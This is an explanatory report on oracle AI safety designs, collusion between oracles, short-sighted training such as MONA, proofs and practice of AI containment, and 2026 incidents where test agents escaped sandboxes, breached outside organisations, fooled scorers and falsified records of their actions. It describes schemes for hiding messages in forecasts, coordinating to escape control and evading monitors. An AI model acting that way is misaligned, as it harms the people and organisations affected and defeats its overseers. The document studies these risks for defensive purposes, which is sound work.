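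Erasing the predictions wouldn't solve this. If doctors can't see them, they choose a treatment unaided, so the oracle is never scored on treatments they would choose only on its advice. A better scoring formula wouldn't solve it either when there is only one oracle. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if people always take the action that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can guarantee that they take the action they would truly prefer. The hospital could reward the oracle for patients' survival rather than for accuracy, but rewarding outcomes generally requires people to write down what they value, which oracles were supposed to make unnecessary.

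Hudson's solution is to make two or more oracles compete. Each oracle's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others:

S_i = s(p_i, o) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ_{j≠i} s(p_j, o)

Here *n* is the number of oracles, p_i is oracle *i*'s prediction for the action people took, *o* is the outcome, and *s* is an ordinary proper scoring rule. The scores always add to zero. If the hospital chooses a more predictable treatment, every accurate oracle becomes more accurate by the same amount, so no oracle gains from steering the choice.

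The hospital also needs a rule for disagreements between oracles. It takes the most favourable prediction any oracle gave for each treatment and chooses the treatment that looks best. Suppose one oracle honestly reports a 20% risk with extra care and the other falsely reports 95%. The hospital uses the 20% figure and provides the care. The honest oracle's expected score is +1.91 and the dishonest one's is −1.91. If both oracles lied, the hospital would withhold the care and both would score zero, but either could gain 1.91 by switching to the truth. An oracle that exaggerated the benefits of a bad treatment would also lose, because the hospital would choose that treatment and expose the error.

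From this, Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no oracle can gain by changing only its own report, and that people take the action they truly prefer in every equilibrium. He also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scoring of this kind can achieve this, so developers can't expect such honesty to arise by accident. When the list of actions is long, people can repeatedly split it in half and ask which half to keep, which reduces 1,000 actions to one in about ten comparisons.

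The guarantee doesn't cover predictions about the actions people reject. Oracles may still be wrong about these, since nothing tests them. Always choosing an action on which the oracles disagree would give them a reason to be honest about everything, but small errors would then make the choice almost random. The proofs also assume that all the oracles know the true probabilities.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities. He deliberately let training take account of how predictions affected a simulated decision maker. With ordinary scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy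 and results both kept rising. In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it.

This is good evidence that the mechanism's behavior matches the mathematics, but only in a toy world where the oracles had no way to interfere with the scores. Two oracles can't both gain from an agreed lie while their scores add up to zero, but they could if the lie led somebody to build a system that gave both of them the maximum reward.

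### Oracles that predict one another

An investor whose forecast is erased can spoil it by asking again or by asking a different oracle. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's simulated market, publishing a forecast of 6 raises a company's profit from 6 to 7.8. If the operators erase the first oracle's forecast and the investor then publishes a 6 from a second oracle, the scoring system compares the first oracle's hidden forecast with a profit of 7.8, so the first oracle would have scored best by answering 7.8. This happens even though the equipment hid the first answer perfectly, because a very similar answer reached the market. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that people can cause the same problem by rephrasing a question or breaking it into parts.

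The post also describes two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as though nobody will read its own answer, but accounts for people reading the other's. In the simulated market, if one oracle publishes a forecast *y*, the other's best forecast is 4.2 + 0.6*y*. If each oracle keeps accounting for the other's response, the forecasts rise from 6 to 7.8, then 8.88, and eventually 10.5. The oracles thus reach the self-fulfilling forecast that the counterfactual design was meant to avoid, even though both boxes remain intact.

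The labs could prevent this by sharing one random device, so that they always erase their answers together. In the erased runs no forecast would reach the market, and both oracles would answer 6. With separate devices that each erase 1% of answers, both answers are erased together so rarely that the oracles still settle on about 10.4. A shared device works only if everyone with an oracle on the same subject cooperates. The oracles must also believe that the device covers all of them, because an oracle that suspects it has missed one will take that other oracle's forecasts into account.

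Designers could instead try to train an oracle to forecast a world without oracles. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that nobody can create such a world to score the forecasts, and that if people in the imagined world have an important question and no oracle, they will probably build one. A single oracle may then end up predicting the answers of its imagined replacements. A reader suggested having the oracle forecast a world where nobody can ever read any oracle's predictions. People there would have no reason to build another, but nobody could score those forecasts either.

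### Coordination without communication

Oracles might also help one another on purpose, even if they can't exchange messages. Armstrong came to think this could defeat both his designs. Suppose two counterfactual oracles each hide the design of a dangerous AI in the last digits of a forecast. Each AI would reward the other oracle, provided that oracle had hidden a design too. When the operators erase the first oracle's answer, people usually still read the second oracle's. If they build the AI it describes, that AI takes control and makes the first oracle's forecast come true. The second oracle benefits in the same way when its answer is erased.

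With a 1% chance of erasure and a score of 0.9 for an honest answer, each oracle's expected reward for honesty is 0.009. If both join the scheme and it always works, each one's expected reward rises to about 0.0099. If hiding the design lowers the score by 0.0002, joining the scheme raises the expected reward whenever its chance of success is above about 0.2%.

Whether the oracles would do this depends on their decision theory, which is the rule an agent uses to connect its choices with their results. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so an oracle that follows it has no reason to start the scheme, because its hidden design benefits only the other oracle. Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a method of reasoning that other agents may share. If two oracles follow it and reason alike, each can conclude that the other will hide a design if and only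 if it does so itself, and both will then hide designs without communicating.

Building one's own oracle to reason causally isn't enough, because someone else's oracle may not reason that way. If the other oracle can predict how the causal one thinks, it can commit itself to hiding a design. The causal oracle then sees that it will be rewarded for joining in, and does so.

Armstrong's repair combines the two theories. The oracle first works out what everyone else would do if they expected it to give a harmless default answer. It then chooses its own best answer, treating their behaviour as fixed. Another oracle that expects the default has nothing to gain by offering a deal, so it answers honestly, and the first oracle's best response is to answer honestly too. But the first oracle is reasoning from a false picture of the world, and another oracle might pretend that it would hide a design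 whatever happened. The oracle must also be certain which machine it is, and a critic doubted that anyone could guarantee this in a trained network, whose inputs might look exactly the same inside a simulation.

A low-bandwidth oracle needs different precautions, because it is rewarded in the world where people read its answer. If several such oracles answer in turn and can see the earlier answers, even causal reasoners can assemble a dangerous message piece by piece, as with the two 5-bit oracles. The oracles should therefore answer at the same time and in isolation.

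Even a single oracle may be dangerous if a dangerous AI is already on the way. Suppose an oracle makes a two-day forecast, and such an AI would appear tomorrow whatever the oracle said. That AI could reward the oracle for having sent a message that led people to build it sooner. An oracle with an overlapping forecast period could then make a similar bargain with the earlier AI, and the chain could continue back through time. Agreeing on a date that no oracle's forecast period may include would break the chain. Limiting forecasts to a few minutes would also help, since an AI would have to take over the world in that time to deliver the reward.

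All of this is speculative, and nobody knows which decision theory a trained oracle would follow. But some precautions are easy to take. A profit forecast rounded to three digits carries about 10 bits, far too few to describe an AI, so rounding blocks the scheme under any decision theory.

### Goals that outlast the episode

The designs are safe only if an oracle is indifferent to what happens to its successors. A counterfactual oracle that cares about the next 1,000 runs as well as the current one could write an answer that persuades the investor to give every later oracle the maximum reward. Suppose the current oracle loses its whole expected reward of 0.009 by doing this, and the manipulation works only once in every 100,000 times the investor reads the answer. Success would add about 991 to the total reward of the 1,000 later runs, so the expected gain is about 0.0098, which is more than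 the oracle loses. Even a perfect box would not prevent this, because the oracle manipulates the investor through the answer that the box is meant to let out.

Different long-term goals would cause different problems. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle aiming for the highest total accuracy would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions. An oracle aiming to minimise its total errors would prefer to receive no more questions. An oracle might also try to make its earlier forecasts come true. If the investor asks about next year's profit and then about something else a month later, such an oracle could use the second answer to make its profit forecast come true.

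An oracle that cares only about its current run could behave similarly if it follows functional decision theory. If it treats its choice as settling what every earlier and later copy does, it may accept a slightly worse forecast now because the other copies will then do the same, and it gains more from their answers than it loses through its own. According to the post, this is especially likely when an oracle expects more questions before the outcome of the current one is known.

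Designers can write a reward that covers one episode, but they can't directly write the goals of a network that learns from it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses whether systems would by default develop goals that extend beyond an episode. One argument is that goals don't normally come with time limits, so making a system indifferent to everything after a certain moment takes extra work. But developers can design the training to penalise longer-term goals. The training might also let a system keep a goal that doesn't quite maximise its reward.

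A good box makes it harder to train longer-term goals out of an oracle. If training runs can't affect one another, an oracle with longer-term goals can't act on those goals, so it gives the same answers and earns the same rewards as an oracle without them, and training has nothing to correct. If the runs did interact, an oracle that sacrificed reward in one run to help another would score worse, and training would discourage this. But it might also teach the oracle to hide its longer-term goals until training was over.

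When a reader of *Underspecification of Oracle AI* commented that oracles would obviously be episodic by default, one of the post's authors agreed that this was more likely than not, but replied that nothing in training pushes towards it and that nobody could yet test for it. The choice between episodic and non-episodic is also too simple. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes other goals that training could favour. A system might care only about the reward that follows from its current action, or it might aim to have influence once deployed, even if that meant less reward. A system with the second goal could behave perfectly in every test, because good behaviour would get it deployed.

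### What short-sighted training achieves

Experiments now show how the span of a reward affects what a system learns. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method that they developed at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to maximise its current reward plus the rewards it expects later. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, uses only what the agent receives for its current step:

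action = argmax_a [ r_I(*s*, *a*) + r_A(*s*, *a*) ]

In this formula, *s* is the situation, *a* is an action and r_I is the immediate reward. The approval r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can therefore learn useful early steps, but only ones whose usefulness the overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

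In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

Another experiment produced something like a side channel. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only its own summary. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances in a warmer or colder tone depending on nationality, and the monitor that checked the summaries didn't detect this. When the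 model was trained with MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.

In the third experiment, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. If it blocked the camera first, it could push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures from the results that the original team released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
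|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

No realistic overseer is always right, so Heath replaced the exact approval with estimates from a trained model. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, as the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn how to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the estimated approval prevents it.

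The source of the approval matters more. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval. The summaries began to signal nationality again, although the training was still short-sighted, because the signal now raised the reward within a single step. The low-bandwidth oracle has the same weakness, but the counterfactual oracle avoids it because it earns reward only for hidden answers.

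*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) adds evidence from models trained only on rewards. Models rewarded for the final outcome came closest to the best long-range plan, while those rewarded for immediate progress came closest to a different rule. As the researchers raised a setting that is zero for purely one-step rewards, the behaviour switched from one to the other between 0.5 and 0.7.

Short-sighted rewards therefore tend to produce short-sighted behaviour, at least in the situations tested. None of these experiments shows that the systems lacked longer-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues say their method only removes the incentive that training would otherwise create for multi-step plans. A model might still carry out such a plan for other reasons, such as a "character" that its developers gave it.

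### Pressure to open the box

A box slows its owners down, and they can always decide to open it. Gwern argues that the pressure to do so will grow as AI improves. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. A competitor who removes the person has no such limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where humans and programs play as teams, the humans chose most of the moves at first. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 teams increasingly won because the humans on the opposing team made mistakes.

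Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than systems that only answer questions. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and practise. The Go program AlphaGo reached a professional level by predicting human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best question-answerer, given enough data to learn when not to act.

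A capable oracle might recommend its own release. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking one for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its owner has. The most powerful of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan would probably put it to work. This advice could be completely honest, and the oracle could give it without any failure of the box.

There is still a good case that an AI can be useful without acting on the world. Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes at length, observed that most software already calculates the best option in one step and displays it or acts on it in a separate one. Google Maps displays a route, and there is no reason for it to mislead the driver. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern's essay also cites, argues that specialised tools will win economically despite the advantages of agents. And much of what Gwern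 counts as agency happens inside the computer, such as deciding which part of a question deserves more attention or how long to think about it. A boxed oracle would keep these advantages even though it couldn't run experiments in the outside world.

The speed argument also depends on the task. If a health ministry spends a week considering an oracle's advice and then a year testing a vaccine, removing the people who consider the advice would save less than 2% of the time. The ministry therefore has little reason to open the box, though a trading firm has a strong one. Even so, developers have mostly built agents so far. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says this is because customers want them. It adds that developers can't just choose to produce a docile tool, since systems trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents.

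Even if the owner never lets the oracle out of its box, somebody else can still release a similar system. If a rival is six months behind, the owner has about six months to use the oracle's answers, for example to find a way of making less restricted systems safe. The owner can gain more time only by persuading the rival to wait.

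## How far can a box be relied on?

Every design described so far needs its box to hold, and nobody knows how likely a box is to fail. One group of computer scientists claims to have proved that people can't contain a superintelligence. Engineers have been more hopeful, at least about containing weaker systems. Since the summer of 2026, two AI developers have also disclosed that systems got out of environments the developers had believed were closed.

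### The proof from the halting problem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) argues that containment is impossible in principle. It defines a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes in data *D* about the world and acts on the result. The machine is containable if some control program stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it run otherwise. So the control program needs a reliable test for harm.

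Their proof that no such test exists uses Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a checker program could. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads another program's code, uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code as input, and does the opposite of what was predicted. When run on its own code, the contrary program stops exactly when the checker predicts that it won't, so the checker is wrong.

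Now suppose that Harm(*R*, *D*) is a perfect test, which returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm people and FALSE if it wouldn't. Take any program *T* with any input *I*, and build a new program from it:

HaltHarm(*T*, *I*): run *T* on *I*, then run HarmHumans()

HarmHumans() is a routine that certainly does harm. Running *T* harms nobody, so the combined program does harm only if *T* stops and the harmful routine gets its turn. Therefore

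Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = TRUE if and only if *T* stops on *I*

No test for harm can be perfect, because a perfect test would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. For example, a program could run another program, *T*, and do harm only if *T* stops. *T* might search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To decide whether the combined program is harmful, the test would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

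Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and could harm people. They conclude that no program can solve the containment problem.

### One program in one box

The theorem is about an infinite family of programs. For a single program with a single input, the right answer is either TRUE or FALSE, so a trivial program exists that prints it. People still have to find out which answer is right, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard that is for any particular program.

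Alfonseca and colleagues suggest that containing a superintelligence would be very hard, and they compare it to identifying "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can recognise them. In 2016 there were still about 40 candidates, with only five working states each, that nobody had proved would run forever. If programs that small are so hard to analyse, the argument goes, a superintelligence should be far harder. But in 2024, 35 years after two researchers had found the record holder, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case, even though the general problem remains undecidable.

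A perfect test also has to reject every harmful program and accept every harmless one, but safety requires only the first. A cautious operator could run only programs that have been proved harmless. She would refuse the Goldbach program and many harmless ones, but she would never run a harmful one, so the theorem limits only the usefulness of what she can run. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers verify programs of restricted kinds, such as those that schedule trains, but they argue that the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against epidemics or poverty, because work on those needs powerful sensors and data about the whole world.

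That answer has some force against a machine that acts freely in the world, but an oracle's designers accept such restrictions from the start. The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle have to judge 32 answers, not predict what its program will do. They may judge badly because they lack foresight, but this is a different difficulty from the one in the proof. The proof also doesn't address whether a real box would hold. It assumes a perfect one, because it treats running *T* as harmless on the grounds that *T* runs on an idealised computer cut off from the outside world.

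When an oracle's answers are themselves programs, no automatic filter can pass every harmless program and block every harmful one. A health ministry that wants software to run its hospitals would therefore have to ask for programs of a kind that people know how to verify.

### What the role-played experiments show

The best-known evidence about human gatekeepers comes from a game in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and another person played the gatekeeper, who would earn $10 for keeping him there. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that he persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts, using only argument.

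Yudkowsky's AI-box games show that a person playing the gatekeeper can lose to another person, but they show little else. Yudkowsky published no transcripts, so nobody can check which arguments worked or whether they depended on the rules of the game. The players were hardly a random sample, and even if they had been, five attempts would be too few to estimate the success rate, because three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A real gatekeeper would have far more than $10 to lose, which should make release less likely, but a superintelligence would also argue better than Yudkowsky, and we can't tell from the game which effect should be larger.

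The game also tests the kind of box that the oracle designs try to avoid. Its gatekeeper talks with the AI and can open the box while the AI still stands to gain from getting out. A counterfactual oracle has already been shut down by the time anyone reads its answer, a low-bandwidth oracle can't argue at length, and BoMAI's episode ends before the door opens. So even if Yudkowsky had won every game as the AI, that would count against a plain boxed oracle much more than against these three designs.

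### Walls against a cleverer opponent

Armstrong has good reason to prefer crude barriers. Intelligence helps an opponent choose among the actions open to it, and a thick wall leaves it few. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that engineers understand the effects of physical barriers well and can keep adding them for as long as they are worried.

Software barriers have a much worse record. For *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy looked up the leading sandboxing products, which run a program inside a restricted virtual computer, in a public database of security flaws. Every product they checked had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and new discoveries were arriving fast enough to suggest that many more remained. They thought it was probably feasible to fix all the flaws a person could easily find,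 but saw no reason to think any of these products would ever hold a smarter-than-human system.

They don't think unplugging the network cable is enough either. A disconnected computer can still falsify the tests people run on it, interfere with the programs that monitor it, or alter its own hardware so that a change survives a reset. Even with nothing leaving the room, any of these would violate the assumption that the scoring system is out of reach.

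The proposed remedy is to combine several different kinds of barrier with alarms, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all. The barriers have to be really different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three barriers fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 2% chance of a flaw that all three share, that rises to about 2.1%, almost all of it from the shared flaw. Barriers inside the system also matter, because they can keep an AI from switching off its alarms or learning what would set them off.

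Babcock and colleagues also worry that if the box is too awkward to work with, a researcher in a hurry will disable something important to get round a limitation. They therefore sort containment into light, medium and heavy, and want developers to match the level to the risk.

*Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* would still count all this as an attempt to out-engineer a superintelligence. Babcock and colleagues largely agree. They present containment as a tool for testing AI systems while researchers develop better ways to make them safe, and not as a long-term solution. There is a stronger case for relying on Armstrong's wall, but a useful box also needs openings. The investor's oracle has to receive her question, print a forecast and get the company's accounts from somewhere, and people have to install and repair its equipment. An opponent's cleverness counts at these openings, and most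 of them run on software.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

The systems that got out in 2026 were not oracles but tool-using agents, which are language models that can run commands, write files and operate other software. Most were being tested on their hacking skill, so their developers had told them to break into something, but not what they ended up breaking into.

OpenAI was running one such test, called ExploitGym, on several models in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report give the company's account. The test environment was built on the assumptions that the agents could not reach the internet and that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate. Both assumptions were false. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got out by exploiting software flaws that were unknown at the time.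 Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

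The agents already had answers that would have passed, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do. According to OpenAI, their effort did not improve their scores. A counterfactual oracle also acts on its own estimate of whether manipulation would benefit it, and in this case a large number of agents did serious damage because their estimate was wrong.

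METR also found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions, always on a small scale. Babcock and colleagues had this failure in mind when they warned that an air gap can't protect the integrity of a test.

METR acknowledges limits to its investigation. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mainly covered the period from July 7 to July 13. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR states that nothing else important was removed without a note in the text. The researchers did not check OpenAI's own account, so the two reports support each other only where they overlap.

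Detection was slow. A team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, during training. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI's security staff repaired and rebuilt it without realising what the agents had been using it for. Agents were back on the internet on July 8, the day OpenAI lists the service as rebuilt. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, and its staff connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the technical report as a list of warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

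OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag bad behaviour. They might have prevented this, but OpenAI had not switched them on for these tests. When it ran its current monitors over the old records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, in hindsight, on a case it had already studied closely.

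Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the internal model that had led the attack, paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release, and began to rebuild its sandboxes. It now requires monitoring for every test or training run in which a model this capable uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

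### Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the six runs.

The false assumption was again that the models had no internet access, but this time the cause was a misconfiguration. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that ran the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and the connection was open, so the models had no barrier to break through. Anthropic had told the models in writing that they were in a simulation without internet access, so when they came across real computers, they assumed these were part of the exercise.

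The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in its reasoning that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that the target was not real. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

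The incidents went unnoticed for up to three months. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had detected the intrusion. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and notified the organisations on July 27. It has since been in talks with METR about an independent review.

The six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, are only those in which a model found the opening and did harm through it. A wrong setting is wrong in every run until somebody corrects it, so this figure doesn't measure how often the box fails. A more persistent model could have produced a much higher figure in the same box.

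### OpenAI's September pause

On September 20 another OpenAI agent escaped from an environment that the company had been strengthening for two months. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the company's explanation. The agent was in a training run where it had to find obscure information without using the internet. In its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

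The first assumption was false, and the blame is shared. OpenAI had misconfigured the network restrictions, and the agent found the error by testing them after its searches had failed. It then put its questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert, which should have triggered an automatic shutdown but didn't. Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later. In August the company's target for its most severe alerts was 30 minutes.

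OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report, connects the pause with a different set of incidents. The pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Those agents were allowed to be online, so these were not containment failures. OpenAI has described a similar case in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The agents were deliberately given internet access, but nobody had told them which uses were allowed, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions outside the practice network.

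OpenAI resumed training on October 1, this time with no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before that, it had teams of its own agents attack the rebuilt environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped from sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. It also said the agents had found no route to the internet that was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that were harder to use or visible to the monitors.

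On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

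### How much of this applies to an oracle?

We can't use these failures to estimate how often an oracle's box would fail. The agents could run commands and send requests to other machines because their work required it, and every such ability is a possible way out. A counterfactual oracle that prints one number from a computer in a sealed room has none of these abilities. Nobody has tested a box like that with a capable system inside, and BoMAI's room has never been built, so the 2026 record is not evidence for or against BoMAI's room or Armstrong's claim about crude physical barriers.

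The human errors are much more relevant to an oracle, because they had little to do with the AI's abilities. Two companies each believed that a connection was closed when it was open. Staff saw warnings in May but did not understand them until July. An automatic shutdown failed in September. An oracle's operators would have to avoid the same kinds of failure. The counterfactual design is especially vulnerable to a failed shutdown, since it needs the shutdown to work in nearly every run, not just in emergencies.

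Armstrong and O'Rorke also assume that an oracle would interfere with its scoring system if it gained from doing so. In July hundreds of agents spent days trying to interfere with theirs, which makes the assumption harder to dismiss as an invented worst case. Their training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and OpenAI found that the behaviour grew more common as the training went on. An oracle that learned from rewards in a flawed environment could acquire the same habit.

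The agents also helped one another, which is a bigger problem for the oracle designs. Their tasks were separate, yet METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an episodic oracle should have no reason to do. OpenAI suspects that the cooperation came from other training that rewarded agents for working together, so an oracle without that training might not behave this way. Still, the cooperation is evidence that giving each run its own task and score doesn't guarantee that a system will try only to do well in that run.

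One piece of advice about the counterfactual oracle was to give it good evidence that its box works, so that it wouldn't act on the chance of a leak. Anthropic's case complicates this advice, because such an assurance is useful only if it is true. Anthropic's models were sure that their box was closed, and this made them less careful because they thought nothing they did could hurt anyone.

There is also some support for the designs' aim of removing the motive as well as the opportunity. OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The sandbox would have had the same flaws, but far fewer agents would have looked for them. That reduction still leaves a substantial risk when a company launches tens of thousands of agents at a time, as OpenAI did in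 July.

The exercise OpenAI ran during its September pause comes closest to a proper test of a box, because the attackers were the company's strongest models rather than people guessing what such models might try. It can be repeated with each stronger model. But a second box would have to contain the new model during the test, and the only boxes available would be those that had held earlier models.

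## How can one find where a design would fail if containment broke?

OpenAI needed its strongest models to attack its rebuilt sandbox. Designers can test an oracle's safety argument on paper long before such a model exists, by supposing that part of the box has failed and working out what the oracle would gain from it. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every assumption that the safety argument uses.
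2. Suppose that one of them is false, and keep all the others.
3. Give the oracle unlimited capability, as in Garrabrant's check, and work out which output now earns the most.
4. Record whether safety is lost gradually or all at once, whether the assumption gets weaker as capability grows, whether the operators would notice, and which other assumptions the same fault would break.

The list of conditions a design depends on has to cover people's habits and the mathematics as well as the containment. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a counterfactual oracle gives useful answers about a medical treatment only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure, when the oracle's answer is hidden from them. Otherwise the scoring system has no result to compare with the answer.

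The scoring formula can also be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke let people ask which of several outcomes is most likely and how likely it is. They build the score from a curve *g*:

S(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) × *g*′(*o*)

Here *F* is 1 if the named outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, *o* is the probability that the oracle states, and *g*′ is the slope of the curve *g*. If the named outcome has a true probability *p*, the oracle maximizes its expected score by stating *p*, and that score is *g*(*p*). The curve must rise with *p* for the oracle to name the most likely outcome. Suppose three companies have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of making the largest profit. With *g*(*p*) = *p*², naming them gives expected scores of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so the oracle names the most likely company. If *g*(*p*) = (1 − *p*)² instead, the scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.81, and the oracle names the least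 likely company, even in a perfect box.

### A leak when the oracle answers two questions

A counterfactual oracle can answer several questions in one run, and Armstrong and O'Rourke add up the scores. Suppose an investor asks about the profits of companies A and B. A will certainly make 6, and B is equally likely to make 0 or 10. The best forecast for B is 5, which has an average squared error of 25. An honest forecast for A has no error, so the average total penalty for honest answers is also 25.

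Now suppose that erased answers sometimes leak. If a forecast of 3 for A got out, it would frighten B's lenders so badly that B would certainly make 0, while A's own profit would stay at 6. The false forecast costs the oracle 9, but it makes B easier to predict. If *q* is the chance that an erased answer leaks, the total penalty is

9 + 100 × *r* × (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *q*)/2 is the chance that B makes 10

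This is less than 25 when *q* is above 60%, so the oracle forecasts A's profit honestly at a leak rate of 59% but not at 61%. In the earlier example with one company, the forecast shifted gradually as the leak rate rose, but adding a second question makes the design fail abruptly.

The assumption that nothing leaks probably gets weaker as the oracle improves, because a more capable oracle may find fainter traces of its answers outside the box and predict more accurately who would panic. The oracle can't tell beforehand which answers the operators will erase, so it forecasts 3 in every run, and A then reports 6. The investor would notice the false forecast, but only after a year. By then, B may have lost its lenders, since people read the forecast in 99% of runs. A network connection that lets the answer out might also let the oracle reach the database of company accounts, which would break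 the assumption about the scoring system too.

The exercise also suggests an easy fix, which is for the investor to ask about only one company per run. The oracle then gains nothing by lying about A, even if every answer leaks.

### Causal influence diagrams

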